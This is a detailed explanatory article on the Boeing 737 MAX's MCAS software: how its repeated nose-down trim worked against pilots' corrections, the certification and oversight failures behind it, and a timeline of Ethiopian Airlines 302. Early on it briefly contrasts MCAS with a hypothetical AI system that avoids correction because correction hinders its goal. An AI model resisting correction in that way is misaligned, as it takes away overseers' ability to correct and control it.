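# Automation that repeatedly acted against operator correction: MCAS and related cases

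## How a machine can work against its operator: controls, trim and override

When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, it had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could trim the nose down. A pilot could bring the nose back up by pressing a switch on the control wheel, but if a faulty sensor kept indicating that the wing was close to losing lift, MCAS would trim the nose down again about five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) found that this cycle repeated after every correction, however long the pilot had held the switch. MCAS played a part in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

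Nobody designed MCAS to resist pilots. Other automated systems have done comparable things just as unintentionally: automatic throttles that undid the pilots' settings, flight computers that pushed an airliner's nose down against the pilot's stick, and a missile battery that fired when its crew did not stop it. "Fight" and "resist" are natural words for such behaviour, but they describe its effect on the crew, not a purpose in the machine. MCAS had nothing to gain from overriding the pilots, unlike an AI system that avoids correction because correction would hinder its goal.

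### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

An airliner's pilots raise and lower the nose with the tail. The tailplane is a small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. The control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface along the tailplane's rear edge. Pulling the column swings the elevator's rear edge up. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, explains that this adds to the downward force on the tail, so the tail sinks and the nose rises about the aircraft's centre of gravity. Pushing the column does the reverse.

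On most jet transports the whole tailplane, or horizontal stabilizer, tilts as well. On the 737 MAX a single electric motor drives it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety board's final report on the Lion Air crash, gives the range of travel as 4.2 degrees with the leading edge up and 12.9 degrees with the leading edge down. Tilting the leading edge up lifts the tail and lowers the aircraft's nose.

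Pilots use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft. An aircraft flies hands-off only at certain combinations of speed, power and attitude, and at any other the pilot has to keep pushing or pulling on the column. To remove that force, the pilot sets the power and attitude, then adjusts the stabilizer until the column stays in place without being held. If the power or speed changes, the pilot must trim again. When the stabilizer is in the wrong position, the aircraft is mistrimmed, and the pilot must keep applying force to the column until the mistrim is corrected.

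If the stabilizer trims the nose down while the pilot pulls to keep it up, the elevator can compensate only over a small range. Beyond that the stabilizer overpowers it, because tilting the stabilizer changes the force on the entire tailplane, while the elevator is only the hinged strip at the rear. The elevator's travel is also limited, and once the column is fully back, the pilot can't move it any further. The pilot also has to hold the elevator in place against a force that grows with airspeed, while the stabilizer stays where the motor left it. On the 737, another device makes the column heavier to pull when the instruments indicate a stall, as Fortune (2018) noted in its report on the Lion Air flight data. A false stall indication could therefore trigger MCAS and also stiffen the control the pilot was using to counter it.

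An automated system's authority is how far, how fast and how often it may move a control. The original MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command, a maximum that applied at low speed. A full command therefore took a little over nine seconds. Each command moved the stabilizer further from wherever it already was, and the system had no limit on the number of commands. From the stabilizer's level position, two full commands with only a tap on the trim switch between them would have used all 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. The FAA concluded that multiple commands produced a mistrim that the crew could not counter with the elevator alone.

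737 pilots were already familiar with automatic trimming. An older function, the Speed Trim System, automatically moves the stabilizer in manual flight to help hold the chosen speed, and is most active during take-off and climb. Two large trim wheels in the cockpit turn whenever the stabilizer moves, whether a pilot or an automatic system is moving it. On most flights, it was therefore normal for the wheels to turn without a pilot's command.

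### Angle of attack and autopilot modes

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, because an aircraft that sinks with its nose level meets the air from below and can have a high angle of attack. When the angle of attack grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Stall warnings and software such as MCAS depend on measurements of this angle.

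The 737 MAX measures angle of attack with a vane on each side of the forward fuselage, a small fin that turns to line up with the passing air. Two sensors in each vane unit measure how far the vane has turned. One feeds the stall-warning computer, and the other feeds the unit that supplies air data to the flight control computers. These computers estimate the wing's angle of attack from the vane's rotation alone. The aircraft can detect a broken circuit in the sensor, but the FAA describes other failures, such as damage or miscalibration, in which the flight computers receive a wrong angle marked as valid.

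An autopilot adds another complication. A simple one holds a height or a heading. More capable ones can also hold a rate of climb, capture a selected altitude, follow a radio beam to the runway or fly an aborted landing. Each of these tasks is a mode, and the mode determines what the autopilot does and how it responds to a given input. Modern systems have many modes and switch between some of them without any action by the pilots. US regulations, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition, require a display of the current mode, including armed modes and automatic changes. They do not accept the position of the selector switch, which shows only what a pilot last selected, as an indication of the mode.

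The effect of the trim switch on the 737 MAX depends on what the automation is doing. With the autopilot engaged in its usual single-channel operation, pressing the switch disconnects the autopilot. In manual flight, it moves the stabilizer and overrides any automatic trim. When a false angle-of-attack reading had activated MCAS, the switch still did this, but releasing it also started the delay before the next nose-down command. Mode confusion means acting on a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in, and it can happen even when a crew handles every control correctly for the mode they have in mind.

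### Overpowering, disconnecting and cutting power

An override is an operator's input that prevails over the automation, whether or not the automation stays switched on. Disconnection switches the automation off, so it stops issuing commands. Cutting power to the motor stops it from carrying out any commands the automation still issues. The certification rule for stability-augmentation systems, as the FAA (2022) reproduces it, requires that pilots be able to counter specified failures without exceptional skill or strength, but lets manufacturers choose whether pilots do so by deactivating the system or by moving the flight controls in the normal sense. A crew can find that one of these remedies works when another does not.

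The simplest way for a pilot to override the machine is to pull harder than it pushes. The 737 has long had a safeguard that interrupts any nose-down command to the trim motor when the pilot pulls the column back, so the stabilizer stops working against the pilot. MCAS had to trim nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing inhibited the safeguard whenever MCAS was active, as KNKT records. An instinctive pull then no longer stopped the trim. Boeing had still reasoned that a pilot could counter MCAS with the column alone. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which cites the Seattle Times, investigators and Boeing tried this in a simulator in December 2018 and found the column "too heavy" to move after two activations that the pilot had not countered.

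An override can also work for a time and then fail. The Lion Air pilots pulled back on the control column and repeatedly trimmed the nose up, which halted MCAS each time. The aircraft gained and lost moderate amounts of height but remained in stable flight until the last half minute or so, when, on Fortune's reading of the data, the crew seemed to be countering the trim less aggressively. Their method worked as long as they kept applying enough nose-up trim, which is a lot to ask of people who are also trying to find out what is wrong.

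Disconnecting an automatic system should stop it from working against the pilot. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can satisfy the rules for autopilots and automatic thrust, gives detailed guidance on making disconnection easy. Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel, and the circular recommends that a finger or thumb be able to reach it without a change of grip. The control for automatic thrust must be on the thrust levers. A system may still fail to disengage when a pilot commands it to, and the rules require manufacturers to assess the effects of that failure.

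A pilot may also disconnect the wrong system. MCAS ran only in manual flight, so switching off the autopilot did not stop it and met one of the conditions under which it could act. Disconnecting the automation also does not undo what it has already done. An autopilot may have been holding a growing mistrim that nobody on board could feel, and when it disconnects, the pilot has to counter all of it at once. The circular calls for an alert before that point, under the heading "Bark before Bite".

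Pilots can still stop MCAS, whatever the sensor reading, by cutting power to the stabilizer trim motor. Either of the two cutout switches behind the 737 MAX's thrust levers does this. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, used the switches and continued to their destination. But the switches also disable the pilots' own electric trim. The stabilizer stays where it was, and the pilots must turn the trim wheel by hand to move it, which is much harder in some conditions than in others. The FAA required an analysis and tests of the force on the wheel because of concerns about its role in the accidents.

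Regulators are wary of cutting power as a general remedy. In its circular, the FAA accepts several alternatives to the quick disengagement control, including a bar on the mode panel and the trim switch on the wheel, but rules out circuit breakers.

### What the system does with a correction

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of how much a machine does by itself. The scale runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that acts autonomously and ignores the operator. It is useful for asking who decides before the machine acts, but less so for MCAS, where the problem was what happened after a pilot had intervened.

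Three questions separate cases that feel alike from the cockpit: what did the operator do, which branch of the system's logic did that input trigger, and what did the system do next? At least four sets of answers are possible.

One way a machine can work against its operator is by treating the operator's input as a reset. MCAS reset when pilots released the trim switch. According to KNKT, this was based on the assumption that they would already have trimmed the aircraft fully back to neutral.

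A system may instead treat the operator's input as a disturbance and compensate for it. Any controller that holds a target measures the gap between the target and the actual value and acts to close it. A car's cruise control adds power when a hill slows the car, and it needs no information about hills to do so. This becomes hazardous when the gap is caused by a person's deliberate input. To an autopilot holding a height, a pilot's steady push on the column can look just like a persistent downdraught, which it counters with more nose-up. If the controller also adds up the error over time, as many do, its response keeps growing while the pilot keeps pushing. If it can also move the stabilizer, the pilot and autopilot can end up holding large opposing forces that nearly cancel. When the pilot releases the column or the autopilot disconnects, the other's force is suddenly unopposed. US rules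 forbid an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force, and the FAA's circular calls for testing to evaluate how the pitch trim behaves during such an override.

A system can also recognize the pilot's command correctly but give its own limit priority. Envelope protection, the software that stops an aircraft from exceeding set limits of speed, attitude or angle of attack, is designed to refuse some commands. There are sound reasons for this, since pilots under stress have pulled healthy aircraft into stalls. But the protection depends on accurate measurements. If the software wrongly computes a high angle of attack, it treats the pilot's pull as a command that would increase the danger, and pulling harder makes no difference.

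The last possibility is that the system proceeds unless someone vetoes it. At level five on Sheridan's scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it allows a restricted time for a veto and then acts. If the operator does nothing, the same suggestion is dropped at level five but carried out at level six. A level-six system can therefore work against an operator who corrects it too late or not at all.

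The Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, could work in this way. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars crews used it against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. It hit its targets, but it also produced what they call an unacceptable number of engagements against friendly aircraft, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. They also warn that operators who no longer control a process from moment to moment tend to lose track of what is going on, and that their manual skills decay. An operator in this position has little time to use the veto and may not realise that it is needed.

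## How MCAS worked and why it acted again after each correction

The 737 MAX needed MCAS because of its engines. They are larger than those on its predecessor, the 737 NG, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce some lift, and because they sit ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, that lift tends to raise the nose. Boeing discovered the effect during preliminary design, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

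US rules require that the control column need a firm pull as an aircraft approaches a stall or turns tightly, which makes it harder to raise the nose too far by accident. On the MAX, the engine housings supplied part of the nose-up force, so a pilot could have raised the nose with a lighter pull than the rules allow. The MAX had to comply even though, according to the FAA, this happened only in small parts of the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which an aircraft can fly), where airliners do not normally operate.

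Boeing could choose its own remedy, and it made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to the existing Speed Trim System. If the stabilizer trims nose down while a pilot is pulling, the pilot has to pull harder to keep the same angle of attack, and the column feels as heavy as the rules require. In a tight turn at high speed, for example, MCAS would add nose-down trim as the pilot pulled, then remove it when the aircraft returned to level flight.

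MCAS therefore used the stabilizer to add force to the column, whereas pilots trim to reduce it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or international aviation authorities, called this a new use that the regulations had never accounted for. The panel believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have required a separate formal analysis if they had known the details, and that this analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The panel disagreed, citing important differences between the two versions.

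### From a high reading to a nose-down command

MCAS could act only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted. Flaps are panels that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. Pilots retract them after take-off, so a sensor that was faulty from the start of a flight did not trigger MCAS until the aircraft was climbing. The measured angle of attack also had to exceed a threshold that varied with Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound). MCAS took the angle from one sensor and did not compare it with the reading from the sensor on the other side of the aircraft.

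The flight control computer then set the size of the command, making it smaller at higher speeds because the same stabilizer movement has more effect when the aircraft is flying faster.

MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position and reset for the next manoeuvre once an accurate sensor showed that the angle of attack had fallen far enough below the threshold. If a faulty sensor's reading stayed high however the aircraft moved, MCAS completed its command and left the stabilizer in its new position.

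MCAS acted again only after the pilot used the trim switch, because releasing the switch reset the system and started a five-second delay before the next command. If the pilot had never touched the switch, MCAS would have issued only one command, but the pilot would have had to hold the resulting mistrim with the column.

### How the mistrim grew

MCAS moved the stabilizer by a fixed increment, whatever its position. This made sense if pilots always trimmed completely, as KNKT found that Boeing had assumed. MCAS was meant to add a certain amount of force to the column, and column force depends on how far the stabilizer is from its trimmed position, where the column needs no force. A fixed movement adds the right amount if the pilot has just trimmed completely, but if the pilot has removed only part of the mistrim, the same movement adds to the mistrim that remains.

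This example is simplified and does not reproduce either accident. An aircraft is in trim with the leading edge of its stabilizer 2 degrees down. It is flying slowly enough for a full MCAS command, and one sensor is stuck on a high reading. Each command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down, and each time the pilot restores 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch. The example keeps the correct trim position constant, although in reality it would change with speed and power.

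| Cycle | Mistrim before the command | Mistrim after the command | Mistrim after the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2.5° | 1.0° |
| 2 | 1.0° | 3.5° | 2.0° |
| 3 | 2.0° | 4.5° | 3.0° |
| 4 | 3.0° | 5.5° | 4.0° |

On the fifth command, the stabilizer would reach its mechanical limit, 6.2 degrees from where it started. The pilot would have reversed more than half of each earlier command, but the mistrim would still have grown by one degree per cycle.

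If each command moves the stabilizer by *c* degrees and the pilot restores *r*, the mistrim after *n* corrections is *n*(*c* − *r*), until the stabilizer reaches its limit. The mistrim stays at zero only if the pilot restores the full amount each time. If MCAS had instead moved the stabilizer to a fixed position 2.5 degrees from its original trimmed position, the same pilot would still have had to keep correcting it, but the mistrim would never have exceeded 2.5 degrees.

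The pilots' electric trim was also slower than MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives its rate with the flaps up as 0.2 degrees a second, so pilots had to trim continuously for 12.5 seconds to remove a full MCAS command, about three seconds longer than MCAS took to apply it. In the example, even a pilot who reacted instantly would have reached the end of the fourth cycle in under a minute and a half. The NTSB notes that the crews on both accident flights only partly countered some of the commands.

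### Why pulling back did not stop MCAS

Boeing designed MCAS to work in tight turns and approaches to a stall, when the pilot is pulling back on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off nose-down trim, so Boeing disabled this column cutout whenever MCAS was active.

Before MCAS, the column cutout did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensor. After Boeing inhibited the cutout for MCAS, a false high reading from the sensor could both start the unwanted trim and disable the simplest way to stop it.

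Pilots who had flown earlier 737s had little reason to expect MCAS to keep moving the stabilizer while they held the control column back. Boeing designed the MAX to handle and feel the same as the NG. The procedure for a runaway stabilizer, in which the stabilizer keeps moving without a command from the pilot, includes holding the column firmly. On earlier 737s, holding it back against nose-down trim also interrupted the trim. When MCAS was active on the MAX, the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot pressed the trim switch or used the cutout switches, or until MCAS completed its command.

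### A more powerful system with an older safety assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, where the commands were smaller. During flight tests, it found that the MAX's behaviour near a stall at low speed was unacceptable with the existing Speed Trim System alone, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The NTSB dates this decision to March 2016, almost four years after Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so the extension required larger commands, up to the full 2.5 degrees.

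Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in his letter presenting the panel's findings that MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication was one reason the consequences were not addressed.

The extension also made it less clear what kind of system MCAS was. Boeing presented it as a way to give the column the required feel. The panel could not rule out that MCAS, together with related functions, also served to identify stalls or protect the aircraft from them. Under accepted FAA guidance, a single failure should not cause a stall identification system to activate by mistake, but it could cause MCAS to do so.

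Boeing did not update its written safety analysis for the new design. It had analysed single and multiple failures for Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E in March 2017. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds did not require it to revise the analysis. According to the NTSB, pilots did reassess the hazards in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged. But Boeing's hazard tests had not simulated the sensor failure that led to the accidents.

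Boeing's analysis of the angle-of-attack sensors had a related gap. Boeing had considered a worst case in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a wrong reading. Because it had already classed that combination as catastrophic, it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore left out a less extreme failure that MCAS had made much more dangerous, in which one sensor gave a wrong reading while the other worked normally.

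The certification process made this easier to miss. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing aircraft, the process concentrated on what Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not require an assessment of how the sensors affected MCAS. The panel recommended adding such an assessment.

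### The hazard rating and the four-second response

Boeing rated an erroneous MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as "major", the second lowest of four ratings ("minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic"). Boeing uses "major" for a hazard that is unlikely to occur and could reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. The rating determines the safety requirements for the equipment, crew procedures and crew training.

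To support the rating, Boeing had pilots in an engineering simulator respond to stabilizer movement at the rate and duration of an MCAS command. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. The simulation did not include the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, or the alerts for disagreement between the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests focused on how pilots responded to an uncommanded MCAS activation, regardless of the cause.

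These tests could show whether a pilot was physically able to counter an MCAS command, but not whether a pilot would recognise one while the stick shaker was operating and the instruments disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to consider all the alerts that might accompany such a failure.

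Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded input and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away any increased force and follow memorised procedures. Boeing said it used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB confirmed that they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

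The four-second response time came from guidance for test flights. Test pilots often allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react before they start to recover. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to design aircraft on the assumption that airline pilots would respond in the same time. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing assumed that a pilot could overcome this without difficulty. A complete low-speed command would move the stabilizer more than twice as far.

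The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time dates back decades, to when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight does not expect one. The panel also cited a NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

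Boeing had evidence from its own simulator that a pilot could respond more slowly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and found the resulting condition "catastrophic".

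The test came to light through a November 2012 email exchange, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. One employee asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough. The other, who had flown one of the sessions and reacted faster, replied that this needed more analysis. The 10-second figure was important because certain failures are classed as catastrophic in certification, and require specific design safeguards, if pilots take at least that long to counter them.

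In the 2012 simulator test, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing eventually assumed that airline crews would respond in four seconds or less, which helped justify the "major" rating. The test should have made Boeing more cautious about that assumption, although one slow response does not establish how long pilots usually take, and Boeing had not yet extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the House staff acknowledged that no specific rule required it to do so.

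### Boeing's reasoning about repeated activation

Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS might activate more than once by mistake. It concluded that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. This follows if the pilot restores the full 2.5 degrees every time, but Boeing's conclusion did not cover a pilot who restored less. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also test what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed, such as when they fail to trim out a malfunction.

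The best evidence in Boeing's favour is the Lion Air flight before the accident, whose crew dealt with the same fault by using the cutout switches. The FAA initially concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could solve it with existing procedures. But the crew trimmed against several automatic commands before they identified the problem and used the switches. Their success did not mean that most crews would find the solution quickly. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across this flight and the two accident flights, and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

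Boeing had also told the NTSB that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it. But the trim from MCAS was intermittent. It stopped whenever the pilot pressed the trim switch, and the stabilizer then stayed still for five seconds after the pilot let go. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS could easily have thought the switch had solved the problem.

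### What pilots and the FAA knew

Most MAX pilots had not heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. A draft of the crew operating manual had described it, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that no formal process had ensured that all the relevant specialists agreed. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was therefore not fully aware of MCAS either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing also rejected an indicator light for the system.

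Boeing expected MAX pilots to be experienced NG pilots and argued that differences between the two models might confuse them. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some pilots went straight to the MAX, including the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines 302. The FAA had asked whether the combined effect of all the changes might call for more training than planned. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing the changes together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016, about two months before Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds.

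The FAA's engineers also had incomplete information about the system. Boeing's description of MCAS was spread over several documents, and neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment mentioned the extension to low speeds. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS safety documents, but later delegated it to the Boeing unit that certifies aircraft on the agency's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The panel reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did this work. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

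The House staff blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was flawed.

The panel supported part of Boeing's answer, agreeing that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to a new version of an old aircraft. But Boeing had not assessed MCAS under the rule that trained crews must be able to use installed equipment safely, and the panel could not determine how the autopilot met one of its requirements.

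In January 2019, an FAA office began reviewing MCAS and its certification. Aviation Week reports that the draft review found Boeing compliant with every requirement, but that House staff read it as implying that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when a second flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed.

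## Ethiopian Airlines 302: why cutting power to the trim motor did not save the aircraft

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had instructions that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. On 7 November 2018, nine days after Lion Air 610 crashed, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required 737 MAX crews to use a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure if certain symptoms appeared. On 10 March 2019, the Ethiopian crew carried out the procedure's central step, using the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor so that MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer. About two and a half minutes later they restored the power, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

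### What the directive told crews to do

Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin the day before the directive. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* quotes the bulletin's warning that false angle-of-attack data could cause repeated nose-down trim, which might restart five seconds after each correction until the pilots moved both cutout switches.

The procedure began with disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle. If the stabilizer kept moving, the crew was to cut power to the trim motor with the cutout switches, leave it off for the rest of the flight, and trim with the hand wheel. According to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, Boeing also said that a crew could correct a large mistrim with electric trim before cutting the power.

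That last piece of advice mattered most for Flight 302, and Boeing offered it as an option in a note. Ethiopia's accident investigators later objected that it matched neither the checklist nor the way pilots had trained. In training, pilots who recognised a runaway stabilizer moved the cutout switches at once and then turned the trim wheel. The directive also omitted that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so a crew could not know that keeping the flaps extended would keep it inactive.

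Regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass Boeing's instructions to pilots but did not require formal training, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions only through a system called Logipad. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, criticised this in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* because the airline had no way to check that pilots had read and understood them.

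### From take-off to the first nose-down command

The captain, who was flying, was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in all. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, reconstructs the flight from its two recorders. The times below are in UTC.

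At 05:38:44, ten seconds after the first officer called for the captain to raise the nose, the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors began to diverge. The left sensor soon indicated 74.5 degrees, while the right never exceeded 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started and continued until near the end of the flight. His airspeed and altitude displays began to read low because the computers used the false angle to correct them.

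The procedure for a stick shaker called for the crew to disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle and gently lower the nose. The captain lowered the nose but left the automatic throttle on and tried three times to engage the autopilot. The investigators offered several possible reasons. Boeing's training manual recommended using automation to reduce workload in abnormal situations. Boeing's bulletin described an angle-of-attack failure that could occur "during manual flight only", which a pilot could take to mean that engaging the autopilot would stop the problem.

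The third attempt to engage the autopilot succeeded at 05:39:23, about 1,000 feet above the ground. A computer had used the false angle of attack to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed. The autopilot adopted that minimum as its target and lowered the nose to accelerate. By the time it disconnected itself at 05:39:56, it had moved the stabilizer one degree nose-down, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,400 feet a minute.

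Meanwhile the captain had ordered the flaps up. The automatic throttle should have reduced the engines from take-off to climb thrust by then, but the false angle-of-attack reading had disrupted the computer that sent its commands. The throttle remained in a mode called ARM, without any explicit warning, and the engines stayed at about 94 per cent fan speed. Neither pilot remarked on this. By 05:40:00 the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and MCAS activated for the first time.

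### Two corrections, then the cutout

The recorder logs the stabilizer's position in units of one degree. Four units is level, and zero is the nose-down end of the range. The figures below are from the Ethiopian report, except the low point of 0.4 units and the drift with the trim motor's power off, which are from SKYbrary.

| Time | What happened | Stabilizer before | Stabilizer after |
|---|---|---|---|
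| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims up, 2 seconds | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, 7 seconds | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims up, 9 seconds | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | First officer uses the cutout switches | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, no power to the motor | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Until 05:43:11 | Drift with the power off | 2.3 | 2.1 |
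| 05:43:11 | Two trim-up inputs, about 1 second each | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, about 5 seconds | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The first command moved the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees. By the time it ended, the captain was pulling on the column with a force of about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), but he pressed the trim switch for only two seconds. The investigators thought he may have done this out of habit, since pilots normally press the switch for two or three seconds at a time.

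After the second command began, the captain called out to "cut it" and pressed the trim switch for nine seconds. This interrupted MCAS two seconds early and undid all of the second command but almost none of the first. The first officer asked whether to use the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the first officer moved them at about 05:40:38. The aircraft was 1,500 feet above the airfield at 332 knots, and the captain was still pulling with 80 pounds of force.

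It is unclear why the captain's recorded trim input ended at that point. The recorder registers a pilot's trim command only when both cutout switches are in the normal position, so the input could have ended because he let go or because the power was cut. The Ethiopian investigators put the cutout about a second after the input ended, but the BEA puts it within the nine seconds. If the BEA is right, the first officer may have cut the power while the captain's correction was working.

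MCAS issued its third command five seconds later. The stabilizer did not move, which is good evidence that the switches had isolated the motor.

### Two and a half minutes without electric trim

The pilots now had to hold the nose up with the elevator, and the average force on the column was 94 pounds. The nose rose when both men pulled and fell when only one did, and the aircraft's vertical speed swung between a climb of 4,400 feet a minute and a descent of 2,500.

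At 05:41:21 the airspeed exceeded 340 knots, the maximum operating speed, and a warning sounded. Both pilots called out the speed, but neither reduced the thrust. The captain's display showed a high airspeed, but a red and black band covered the whole speed scale, which together with the stick shaker suggested that the aircraft was dangerously slow.

At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said no and asked whether to try it manually. Nine seconds after the captain's question, he reported that this was not working either. AVweb, writing from the preliminary report, could not tell whether the first officer had tried the wheel or the electric switch on his control column, but according to the final report it was the wheel. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, which reproduces much of the Ethiopian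 analysis, reports that the voice recorder picked up about four seconds of intense effort.

The captain asked to return to Addis Ababa while still trying to climb to 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude in the area. Shortly after 05:43:04 he told the first officer that the pitch was "not enough" and then said "Put them up". A click followed that sounded like the cutout switches returning to normal. The recorder then registered two short trim-up inputs, which it could not have done if either switch had still been in the cutout position.

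At almost the same moment the crew tried to engage the autopilot, and its warning sounded. They may have had a reason to try it, because MCAS did not operate while the autopilot was engaged, and the autopilot needed electrical power to trim. The investigators say only that the crew was probably looking for another way to relieve the force. In their simulator trials, an attempt to land with the same mistrim and the power still off failed, which suggests that leaving it off was not safe either.

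The autopilot did not engage. Five seconds after the second short input, MCAS moved the stabilizer for the last time. The pilots' average pull fell from 100 to 78 pounds over three and a half seconds, while the nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. They pulled hard again but could not bring the nose back up. The Ethiopian report gives the greatest force as 110 pounds in its summary and 180 in its detailed account. The recordings ended 23 seconds after the MCAS command began, with the aircraft at 500 knots and its nose more than 40 degrees down.

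### Why the wheel was so hard to turn

The hand wheel drives a cable, which turns the screw that tilts the stabilizer. Fifteen turns of the wheel move the stabilizer by one degree. When the first officer tried the wheel, the stabilizer was 2.7 degrees from the trimmed position, so a full correction would have required about 40 turns. Even if the wheel had turned easily, at one turn per second, this would have taken about 40 seconds.

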